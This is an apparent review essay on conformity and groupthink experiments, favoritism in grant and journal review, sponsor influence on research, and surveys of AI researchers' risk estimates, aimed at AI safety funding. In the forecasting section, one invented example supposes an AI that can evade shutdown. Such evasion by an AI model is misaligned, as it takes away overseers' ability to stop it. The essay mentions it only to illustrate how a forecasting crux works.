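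## Laboratory experiments on conformity, groupthink and dissent

Experimenters can assign people to groups at random, so they can separate influence from prior similarity, which can't be done with network data. Their results show that group pressure is strong but support only parts of Irving Janis's theory of groupthink.

### Majorities and allies

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which a college student sat among six to eight others, and each said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone get fewer than 1% of such comparisons wrong. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority went along with its errors 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never went along, and a few nearly always did.

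Asch interviewed the students afterward. Some had concluded that they must be wrong. Others suspected that everyone was copying the first speaker but agreed anyway. All those who gave in underestimated how often they had done so, which suggests that experts would also underestimate how often they defer to colleagues if surveyed.

A single opponent had almost no effect, with subjects making errors 3.6% of the time. Two opponents raised that to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but fifteen had no more effect than three. An ally mattered much more than extra opponents. When one other person answered correctly, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Errors still fell to 9% when Asch had a helper disagree with the majority by choosing a line even further from the truth. But when an ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, subjects gave in about as often as people who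 had never had an ally. A field that drives out its one outspoken critic could therefore also lose dissent from others.

The basic result has held up, although the average error rate in replications is lower than Asch's. Bond and Smith found an average of 25% across 44 close replications. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 202 usable subjects and found 33%, or 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also asked five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. 72% of subjects said trade unions should have more power when the rest of the group said yes, compared with 29% when the rest said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points. The subjects may never have thought much about those questions, so the gap would presumably be smaller for experts answering questions about their own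 field.

### Sharing facts and sharing guesses

Groups can also choose badly without any pressure. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked four-person groups of students to pick the best of three candidates for student body president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups picked the strongest candidate. In other groups, each member's information sheet left out most of that candidate's good points, although the four sheets together contained all of them. Fewer than a quarter of those groups picked that candidate. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

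Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all four know has about a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Stasser and Titus found that groups made no better decisions when their members disagreed at the start, but later experiments found that they did, even when nobody's first choice was the best option.

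Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, removed discussion. They put 144 students in Zurich into separate cubicles, in 12 sessions of 12, and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. Each student answered each question five times. Between answers, depending on the question, students saw nothing, the group's average, or everybody's guesses. The experimenters paid only for accuracy, so nobody gained by agreeing. Seeing other people's guesses sharply narrowed the range of answers without significantly reducing the group's error, yet the students became more confident.

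A simple identity explains how guesses can converge without the group getting any closer to the truth:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − variance of the guesses

Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. The individual squared errors are 400 and 1,600, which average 1,000, and the variance is 900. The two then see each other's guesses and move to 105 and 115. The average individual squared error falls to 125 and the variance falls to 25, but the group's squared error is still 100. An outsider is now worse off, because the truth no longer lies between the two guesses. Lorenz and colleagues found the same pattern in their data after taking logarithms, which they did because many students were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

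Whether social influence makes a group more or less accurate depends on the guesses people start with. Even in Zurich the group's error fell slightly, and Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that accuracy improved when people saw others' estimates. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants to explain why findings conflict. When a few people start with wildly high guesses, which dominate a plain average, a discussion in which some members carry more weight tends to bring the group closer to the truth. The same kind of discussion tends to make the group less accurate when the first guesses are spread evenly around a middle value.

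Experts who have talked to one another may therefore be right, but how closely their answers agree is a poor guide to how confident they should be.

### What survived of Janis's theory

Janis based his theory of groupthink on histories of government decisions, and other researchers tested it in experiments. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed 11 laboratory studies, each of which tested only some of the conditions that Janis thought produced groupthink. The studies gave little support to his main condition, a cohesive group.

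Flowers (1977) had groups play school administrators deciding what to do about an aging teacher who can no longer keep order in class. Some groups were friends and others were strangers. A trained leader ran each discussion either directively or openly, and each member had some facts that the others lacked. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts, but friendship made no difference.

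Leana (1985) asked groups to decide in what order to lay off six employees. Groups whose leaders announced a preference early tended to adopt it, though their members agreed with it less in private. Members of cohesive groups shared more of what they knew than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis predicted. People may find it easier to contradict someone they know, which would explain this result.

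Other experiments had mixed results. Courtright (1978) found the least disagreement in cohesive groups that he had told to limit their discussion, which suggests that cohesion can do harm when combined with poor procedure. Moorhead and Montanari (1986) found that cohesive groups discouraged dissent more but censored themselves less and considered more alternatives. Mullen and colleagues (1994) combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall link between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though they found hints of harm in larger groups held together by liking rather than by commitment to the task.

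*Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992) is the most careful study of the historical cases. It used a standard set of statements to describe how each group had behaved in accounts of ten government decisions, then compared each description with ideal cases of groupthink and careful deliberation. All seven of Janis's classifications held up, including the Bay of Pigs as groupthink. Isolation, one-sided leadership and poor procedure, taken together, strongly predicted that a group would put agreement first, while cohesion and outside stress hardly did. Ten cases are few for this kind of analysis, and the historians who wrote the accounts already knew how each decision had turned out.

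The table sets the two kinds of evidence side by side, as Esser reports them.

| Janis's condition | Laboratory studies | Historical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak, mixed or no support in seven studies | Did not predict groupthink |
| Directive leader | Support in four studies, mixed results in a fifth | Strong predictor, together with isolation and poor procedure |
| Poor procedure | Support in three studies, no effect in a fourth | Strong predictor, as above |
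| Isolation from outsiders | One study, with mixed results | Strong predictor, as above |
| Similar members | No tests | Among the three best predictors in McCauley's analysis |
| Stress | Some support in a few studies | Did not predict groupthink |

The row on similar members is the most relevant to homophily. McCauley (1989) re-examined Janis's cases and found that similarity, isolation and a leader who pushes a view were the best predictors of groupthink. All of the groups were cohesive, including the ones that decided well. For AI safety, this means that friendship among members of a grant committee is weak evidence of groupthink. Better evidence is whether the chair speaks first, whether the committee follows a method, and whether anyone in the room has a different outlook.

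McCauley also found that members went along while privately disagreeing in only two of his six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. In the other four, they came to believe what the group believed. A confidential survey therefore can't rule out groupthink when private opinions match public ones, although a gap between them is good evidence of pressure.

A bad outcome doesn't prove groupthink either. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) found that American decisions in 19 international crises tended to turn out worse when the process had more flaws. But President Carter's 1980 attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran failed, and Tetlock and Peterson classed the decision to launch it as careful deliberation.

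Janis's eight symptoms are also hard for critics to use as a checklist because nobody has found a reliable way to measure them. Richardson (1994) gave 284 people a commercial questionnaire with five questions on each symptom. Answers about the same symptom should have agreed with one another, but their consistency ranged from 0.02 to 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Outsiders have even more difficulty because they can't see most of the symptoms.

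Esser thought it was too early to accept or reject groupthink theory. In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller had already proposed replacing it with a general model of group problem solving. Progress since then has been slow. In *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, Rose (2011) counted 24 variables in the groupthink model and found adequate tests of only a few.

### Real dissenters and assigned ones

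Janis wanted leaders to assign someone to argue against the favored plan. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that such a devil's advocate could substitute for an authentic dissenter, someone who holds the opposing view. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and used computers to discuss how much money an accident victim should get. All of them favored less than $150,000. The messages they read came from a script, and in some groups one supposed member argued for a much larger sum. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed they were the member's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. Afterward, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who believed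 the dissent was real had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who believed they had heard a devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for their original view.

The second experiment measured the number and quality of solutions to a management problem after eight rounds of discussion. Nemeth used three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one who was known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one who was known to believe it. Only the authentic dissenter improved the solutions, although the arguments were again identical. Nemeth reports the direction of these differences but not their size. She argues that people don't take a role-player seriously as a challenge because they can't persuade a role-player to change sides.

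Other experimenters agree that real disagreement works better than a devil's advocate, but some also find a use for the devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups normally look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and members who really disagreed reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found less continued investment in a losing choice among groups that combined real disagreement with a devil's advocate.

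*Uncovering hidden profiles* found more support for devil's advocacy. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply talked, though they also had more personal friction. Nemeth, however, mainly compared the advocate with a real dissenter. The tasks also differ. In a hidden-profile task, an advocate only has to bring neglected facts into the discussion, which is easier than making people doubt a view they already hold.

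Real dissent may also be less useful outside the laboratory than Nemeth's results suggest. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles on managers who disagree about strategy, notes that four decades of research had produced no consistent evidence that such disagreement improves decisions or company performance. Unlike Nemeth's participants, managers who disagree have to keep working together afterward.

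### From one session to a research field

Most of these groups were made up of strangers, and nobody knows how much that matters. Franzen and Mader leave open whether friends would press harder for agreement or tolerate dissent better. At one of the three colleges in the original line experiment, the majority consisted mostly of the subject's friends and acquaintances. Subjects there made errors 33.4% of the time, compared with 43.0% and 39.3% at the other two colleges, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

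The cohesion in laboratory experiments was also weak. Experimenters created it by telling people that their personalities matched or by having them wear group labels. Effective altruists who have shared a moral outlook, a house and a funder for ten years have much stronger ties. The failure of cohesion to produce groupthink in the laboratory therefore doesn't prove that such ties are harmless.

Researchers also have far more to lose than a franc, because they may need the people they contradict for a job, a reference or a grant. That should make the pressure to conform stronger than in any of these experiments. But researchers can also check their colleagues' work for months, publish in a journal that their colleagues don't control, or join a rival group, and science rewards people who prove an accepted view wrong. An hour-long experiment leaves out both the career risks and these chances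 to correct a mistake, so we can't use it to judge which has the larger effect.

Random assignment lets experimenters show that a group can change what people say, because it removes homophily by not letting anyone choose their group. For the same reason, we can't use the experiments to estimate what share of the agreement in AI safety comes from pressure and what share comes from people joining because they already agreed. We also can't use them to study either kind of capture, because none of the participants worked for, or took money from, a company with a stake in the answer.

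## Studies of favoritism and sponsor influence in other professions

Grant reviewers, journal editors, promotion committees and patent examiners often know the people they judge, and some have a stake in the decision. Economists have linked records of thousands of these decisions to what later happened to the winners, and sometimes to the losers, to find out whether decision-makers hold people with connections to a lower standard or simply know more about them.

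### The outcome test

Suppose a grant committee estimates each project's eventual value on a scale from 0 to 100 and funds every project whose estimate reaches a bar. Outsiders can't see the estimates or the bar, but they can see how the funded projects turned out. If the estimates are right on average, projects that barely cleared the bar will turn out to be worth about as much as the bar required. So if the committee sets a bar of 50 for friends and 60 for strangers, the friends who barely got in will later do about 10 points worse than the strangers who did. Comparing projects at the margin like this is the strict form of the outcome test. If friends and strangers do equally well at the margin, they faced the same bar, regardless of how many friends were funded.

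Most data show only how the winners did on average, and this average also depends on how far they exceeded the minimum standard for selection. The table gives invented examples.

| Applicants | Bar | Winners at each score | Average winner | Weakest winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 60 | 10 at 60, 10 at 70, 10 at 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Friends, equally able | 50 | 10 at 50, 10 at 60, 10 at 70, 10 at 80 | 65 | 50 |
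| Friends, many of them excellent | 50 | 10 at 50, 10 at 60, 10 at 70, 30 at 90 | 75 | 50 |
| Friends, many of them borderline | 60 | 30 at 60, 10 at 70, 10 at 80 | 66 | 60 |

Comparing averages gives the right answer when friends and strangers are equally able. But 30 excellent friends, who would have won under any bar, raise the friends' average to 75 and hide the favoritism. And if many friends are borderline, their average falls below the strangers', which looks like favoritism even though the committee treated everyone alike.

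Researchers can better estimate how applicants who won only because of a friend performed when evaluators are assigned at random. Suppose 200 applicants each have a friend among the evaluators, and a lottery assigns half of them to that friend. Of the 100 judged by a friend, 30 win, and their projects score 66 on average. Of the other 100, 20 win, and their projects average 70. If the friends only added winners, 20 of the 30 would have won anyway. Those 20 account for 20 × 70 = 1,400 of the group's 30 × 66 = 1,980 points, which leaves 580 points for the ten extra winners, an average of 58. The overall average fell by only 4 points, but the extra winners' projects scored 12 points lower than the others. If the friends had been spotting good applicants whom everyone else overlooked, the extra ten would have done well.

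### Reviewers who know the work

Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, studied 93,558 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of about 30 scientists reviewed the applications between 1992 and 2005. NIH rules bar coauthors, advisers and colleagues from voting on an application, so Li looked at a looser tie, whether a reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

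In Li's model, a reviewer sees the quality of an application imperfectly, but more clearly if it is in the reviewer's own area. The reviewer also gets some private benefit when work in that area wins. Bias and knowledge then have different effects. Bias raises the chance of funding for every application near the reviewer's own work, good or bad. Knowledge makes decisions follow quality more closely, so it helps the good applications and hurts the poor ones. In simplified form, Li estimated

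chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × (quality × closeness)

where c measures bias and d measures the extra knowledge.

To fit this equation, Li also needed to know the quality of the rejected applications. NIH applicants usually submit research that is nearly finished, and they often publish it even if they don't get the grant. Li matched application titles to articles the same people published within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Li then counted how often other scientists later cited those articles.

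Good scientists also get more citations from reviewers, so closeness and quality are correlated. To separate them, Li used the difference between permanent committee members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who come in for a single meeting. Permanent members have more influence, since they typically take on eight to ten applications each and temporary members only one or two. The two groups are much alike as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li compared applicants at the same meeting whose work had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent members.

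In the raw data, each additional permanent reviewer who had cited an applicant was associated with a 3.3-point rise in the chance of funding, from an average of 21.4%. The rise fell to 1.5 points once Li controlled for the applicant's record, and to 0.7 points in the comparison of applicants with the same number of citing reviewers. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from differences among the applicants rather than favoritism.

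Li attributed 0.5 of the remaining 0.7 points to bias, which gave an applicant the same advantage as a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But the committees also judged the quality of these applications more accurately. An extra 100 later citations went with a 0.67-point higher chance of funding if only a temporary member had cited the applicant, and a 1.09-point higher chance if a permanent member had. When Li simulated committees that treated every applicant as a stranger, about 2,500 decisions changed, and the funded research produced 2 to 3% fewer publications and citations.

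That is a small net benefit, and the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), describes expertise as only "weakly" outweighing bias. Citations may also overstate the quality of insiders' work. Li points out that established scientists attract citations partly because they are established, which would make a biased decision look justified. Favoritism can also do harm that citations don't measure. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded* (2017), Li worries that students from minorities or rural colleges may look at a clubby field and decide not to enter it.

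Closeness doesn't always help an applicant, either. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* reports on a study in which the harshest reviews often came from reviewers who knew the field best.

### Advisers, coauthors and colleagues

Closer ties between candidates and evaluators seem to be more of a problem. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) studied Spain's national system for promoting academics, which assigned evaluators to committees at random. Chance therefore determined whether candidates faced someone they knew, so more talented candidates couldn't have arranged to have more friends on the committee.

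In their working paper, Zinovyeva and Bagues estimated that having a coauthor or former adviser on the committee helped a candidate as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. A weaker tie, such as having an evaluator who had sat on the candidate's doctoral thesis committee, helped a quarter as much.

They then looked at the records of the promoted candidates. Those promoted with a weak tie went on to publish more than other promoted candidates, so their evaluators had probably known something useful. Those promoted with a strong tie had worse research records. In the published version, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) conclude that bias outweighs information when the evaluator is the candidate's adviser, colleague or coauthor. *Promotion through Connections* (2017) used a different method to study academic promotions in Spain and Italy and political promotions in China, and also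 found signs of both favors and information.

This fits Li's more favorable result, because the NIH had already removed the kinds of ties that did harm in Spain. A funder can therefore let reviewers judge work they have cited while barring them from judging their coauthors and friends. In a small field that may leave very few reviewers, but the Spanish results suggest that a weaker expert with no ties often does better than a stronger one with close ties.

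In *Networks and Productivity*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2012) tested for favoritism among journal editors, using more than 50,000 articles from 30 economics and finance journals, going back to 1955. They compared how much a university published in a journal while one of its professors was the editor with how much it published there in other years. For example, Drew Fudenberg of Harvard became an editor of *Econometrica* in 1996, so they would look for a rise in Harvard's articles there from 1998, allowing two years for review and printing. They also adjusted for changes in the size of each journal and in each university's output.

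Brogaard et al. found that a university's publications in a journal roughly doubled while one of its faculty was editor and dropped soon after the editor left. Its publications in other journals didn't jump, so the department hadn't simply become more productive. Articles by editors' colleagues also received 10 to 20% more citations than others in the same journal and year. Brogaard et al. concluded that editors used what they knew about their colleagues to find good papers.

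Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Network Effects or Rent Extraction*, checked who had written the extra papers. In 106 economics journals between 1990 and 2011, a department published 27% more in a journal while one of its members was on the editorial board, and board members wrote or cowrote 73% of the increase. In a set of journals almost identical to the earlier study's, they wrote or cowrote essentially all of the increase. Members published twice as many solo articles in a journal while they were on its board, and these received about 23% fewer citations than the solo articles they published there when they weren't.

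The rest of the department published 11% more, with no significant change in citations. Ductor and Visser therefore found no evidence that editors discovered their colleagues' overlooked papers or held colleagues to a lower standard. If there was favoritism, it benefited the board members themselves. An audit of grants should separate an insider's own projects from those of the insider's friends, because pooling them led to the wrong conclusion about economics journals for several years.

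### Future employers

Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves a legal monopoly, and some later take better-paid jobs at the firms whose applications they handled. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, describe the worry as lax supervision in exchange for a later job. They linked examiners' careers to over 1 million patent decisions (Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners*, 2018).

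The 2018 version of their working paper found that examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, according to the blog post *Research shows that patent examiners are more likely to grant patents* (2018). This was an increase of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate, which implies a rate of about 76 to 80% for those firms, compared with a baseline of about 68%.

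Homophily could produce the same pattern. An examiner who admires a company's engineers might approve more of their inventions and later want to work with them, without trading anything. Two further results make this explanation less likely. According to the abstract of *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, examiners were also lenient toward firms that might have hired them but didn't, and the effects were strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners. Admiration for a firm's engineers shouldn't depend on whether the firm is hiring. An earlier draft, *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2017), identified likely future employers by location.

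The patents that examiners granted to these firms also had broader claims and received fewer citations from later patents. This outcome test again compares averages, but it suggests that the public got worse patents. The evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture because it does not show intent by the firms. An examiner may be generous in the hope of a job that no one at the firm has hinted at.

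The result also may not carry over to other agencies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) contrasts the patent office with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where a study of division heads suggested possible cultural bias instead. A patent examiner makes many similar decisions about named firms, which makes favors easy both to do and to detect. Someone who writes three or four long reports a year on AI models would be much harder to study.

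### Gatekeepers

A powerful scientist can shape a field without sitting on any committee, because outsiders may not bother to challenge someone with so much influence over jobs, journals and grants. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this by looking at what happened when 452 eminent life scientists died young. An early death has little to do with whether a field is running out of ideas, so it comes close to an experiment in removing a leader.

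After a star's death, the star's collaborators published much less in the field, while everyone else published more, by an average of 8.6% according to the working paper. Many of the new articles came from people who hadn't worked in the field before. These articles drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited, which suggests that outsiders hadn't stayed away for lack of useful ideas.

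Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star who was still alive, which is closer to a chilling effect than to active suppression. They also found that outsiders entered mainly where the remaining insiders were less hostile to ideas from outside the field, and that a shortage of resources kept some people out. So a field can stay closed for some time after its star dies.

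Stars also help their collaborators. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied the same kind of deaths and found that high-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators whose work was intellectually close to the star's. A tight cluster of like-minded researchers may therefore improve its members' work while making it harder for new ideas to enter. Admirers and critics of such clusters tend to cite only one of these effects, which is misleading.

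### Four ways a sponsor can influence research

Drug companies pay for many of the studies of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs or devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked. If half of the other studies favored a product, about 64% of the company-funded ones would.

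The conclusions of company-funded studies also matched their results less often, with a ratio of 0.83, although only six papers had data on this. Part of the ratio of 1.27 could have an innocent explanation, since companies will mostly pay for large trials of products that did well in small ones. That wouldn't explain why the conclusions matched the results less often.

A sponsor can influence research in at least four ways, and each needs different evidence.

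A sponsor can influence research by choosing which questions it funds. Every study may be honest and competent while nobody studies the side effect or the cheaper alternative. Reading the published papers more carefully won't reveal this influence, because the evidence is in the topics that no one gets money to work on.

A sponsor can also influence a trial's design, for example by comparing its new painkiller with too small a dose of an old one. A trial can pass the usual checks for bias, such as whether patients were assigned at random and whether doctors knew who got which drug, and still make an unfair comparison. This may be why Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks couldn't explain the difference between company-funded and other studies. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) adds that sponsors might also influence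 the conduct of the study, the analysis and the "spin" in the conclusions.

Suppression happens after the results are in. If a company runs 20 trials, 10 of which favor its product, and withholds 5 of the unfavorable ones, 10 of the 15 published trials (67%) are favorable. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, note that contracts limiting academic authors' independence are common. Suppression is the easiest of the four to prove, because there may be a contract to read, and a public register of planned trials shows which ones were never published.

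Sponsor influence is hardest to see when sponsors select researchers who were already friendly to them. Holman and Bruner, in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, argue from the history of medicine and a formal model that industry money can bias a research community "without corrupting any particular individual". This requires only that researchers use different methods and that the system rewards productive ones.

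Suppose 50 researchers use a method that favors a company's product 60% of the time, and another 50 use a method that favors it 30% of the time. Each does one study a year, so 45% of the studies are favorable. The company then gives each researcher in the first group enough money to do two studies a year, and the share of favorable studies rises to (100 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.3) / 150, or 50%. The first group now publishes twice as much as the second and trains twice as many students, so two-thirds of the next generation use its method. If the company keeps funding them at the same rate, the share of favorable studies reaches 54%. The share rises even though no researcher has changed a result or a belief, and every grant went to someone with a good record.

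This makes selection very hard to distinguish from homophily. In both cases the funder and the researcher agreed before the grant, the grant came with no conditions, and the researcher can truthfully say that nobody applied pressure. The practical difference is whether people who use the other method can find money elsewhere. If they can, the friendly funder has less influence on the field as a whole. Holman and Bruner also suggest that independent funding may be less effective as a remedy than it seems.

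Philanthropic funders of AI safety don't sell a product, but they can select grantees in the same way, favoring those who hold a particular view of the problem. Interviewing grantees about pressure would not reveal this selection.

### Which of these studies could work for AI safety grants

| Original study | Version for AI safety grants | Data it would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Compare how well evaluators' scores predict later results, for applicants near their own work and for others | All applications, including rejected ones, with scores, evaluators' names and later results | Many rejected projects never happen |
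| Brogaard and colleagues; Ductor and Visser | Count an organization's grants before, during and after one of its people works for the funder | Dated grants and staff histories | A funder may hire someone because it is expanding into that person's area |
| Zinovyeva and Bagues | Assign applications at random among qualified evaluators | Declared ties, decisions and later results | Only the funder can do it |
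| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Check whether grant officers were more generous to organizations they later joined | The officer responsible for each decision, and later jobs | Few officers, and few moves |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Track newcomers after a leading researcher or funder leaves the field | Dated publications and grants | Few departures, most of them not accidental |
| Lundh and colleagues | Compare the results of company-funded and independent studies of the same question | A register of planned studies, with funders | Few studies that are similar enough |

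Outsiders could begin with the editor design, which needs no confidential files if a funder publishes its grants and staff changes. It can show that grants rose when a connected person arrived, but not whether the funder lowered its standards. Testing that requires the rejected applications, which only funders have.

Detecting favoritism can require a large sample. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications, half of them from connected applicants, and accepts 20% overall. The two groups' success rates could easily differ by 5 percentage points through luck alone. Detecting a gap as small as the 0.7 points that Li found would take around 50,000 applications, even with a simple comparison. A small audit that finds no favoritism therefore rules out only large amounts of it. But the effect of close ties in Spain was large enough that it should show up in far fewer cases.

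Citations would be a poor measure of later success here. If connected researchers mostly read and cite one another, a grant to a friend will look successful whether or not the work was good. It would be better to hire judges from outside the field to rate the finished work without seeing the researchers' names. Funders could also pay rejected applicants a small fee to report what they did instead, though this would only help assess projects that went ahead without a grant. Grants for campaigning or policy work are even harder to judge, because people disagree about whether success would be good.

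A funder's departure is also less informative than a scientist's death. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, its money disappeared along with its influence, so a fall in new entrants afterward wouldn't show whether the fund had been keeping anyone out.

A funder that wanted a credible answer could use the Spanish design in its next grant round. Whenever two evaluators are qualified to judge an application but only one knows the applicant, the funder could toss a coin to choose between them, record the choice and check the projects in three years. Some applications would go to the evaluator who knows less, but judging by Li's figures, the loss of quality would probably be small.

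## Surveys and forecasts: how far AI safety researchers disagree

The first of the four tests, the range of published views, has more public data behind it than the others, because anyone can ask researchers what they think but only a funder can audit its own rejected applications. AI safety researchers can disagree about how large the danger is, about timelines (how soon the most capable systems will arrive), and about whether to work inside the labs, regulate them or stop them. Someone who puts the risk at 2% may still want a ban, and someone who puts it at 40% may take a job at Anthropic, so agreement on one of these questions is weak evidence of agreement on the others.

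### The size of the risk

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results.

Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Another 661 people were asked only about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Small differences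 between surveys mean little if a change of wording can double the answer.

Most of these people didn't work on safety. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that was warning about superintelligence long before the current labs existed, asked about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk two questions, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Individual answers covered most of the scale. This question also included outcomes short of extinction, so we should expect higher numbers than in the AI Impacts survey, but probably not six times higher.

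Named researchers also disagree widely in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title almost literally. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who have both done alignment research, argued in 2023 that AI is easy to control. Field (2025) cites the extremes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, with the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun at effectively zero. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, think such probabilities are too unreliable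 to guide policy.

Two studies tested whether argument would narrow disagreement. The first, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran for several months in 2022. Its participants were experts on AI and other dangers, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. They forecast alone, then in teams, and could earn money for persuading others. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. When a few people who answered zero are left out, the middle 90% of forecasts ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

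The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) checked the tournament's short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The experts had given probabilities of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that AI models went on to reach on three benchmarks, and the superforecasters had done worse. This is a reason not to treat the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk as the neutral one, though it doesn't show that the experts' estimate is right.

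The Institute's next study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a question that divides them. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics argued for weeks, but their forecasts changed little. The worried group's final median forecast was a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Both groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions about the near future whose answers would change somebody's mind.

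An invented example shows how a crux works. A skeptic puts the risk at 1% and a worried forecaster puts it at 20%, a gap of 19 points. They ask whether testers will find an AI that can evade shutdown by 2030. The skeptic gives this a 10% chance, and would change their risk estimate to 5.5% if it happened and 0.5% if it didn't. The worried forecaster gives it a 60% chance, and would change theirs to 26% if it happened and 11% if it didn't. The gap would therefore grow to 20.5 points if it happened and shrink to 10.5 if it didn't. Using the average of their two chances, 35%, the expected gap is 0.35 × 20.5 + 0.65 × 10.5, or 14 points, which is 5 points smaller than the original gap. One of the best cruxes that the real participants found was expected to close about 1 point out of 20.

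The two groups disagreed less about the next thousand years, so much of their dispute was about how soon harm would come. For that period, and for a wider set of harms that included large falls in population or well-being, the skeptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%.

The estimates in the table answer different questions, so only large gaps between rows are meaningful. The last row comes from Metaculus, a public prediction site, as reported in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

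| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of power | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on AI risk | Future drastically worse because AI didn't do what its deployers intended | Median 30% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
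| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration | 11 worried forecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median 20% |
| Adversarial collaboration | 11 skeptics | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median 0.12% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Users of the site | Extinction or near extinction from AI by 2100 | Mean of about 3% |

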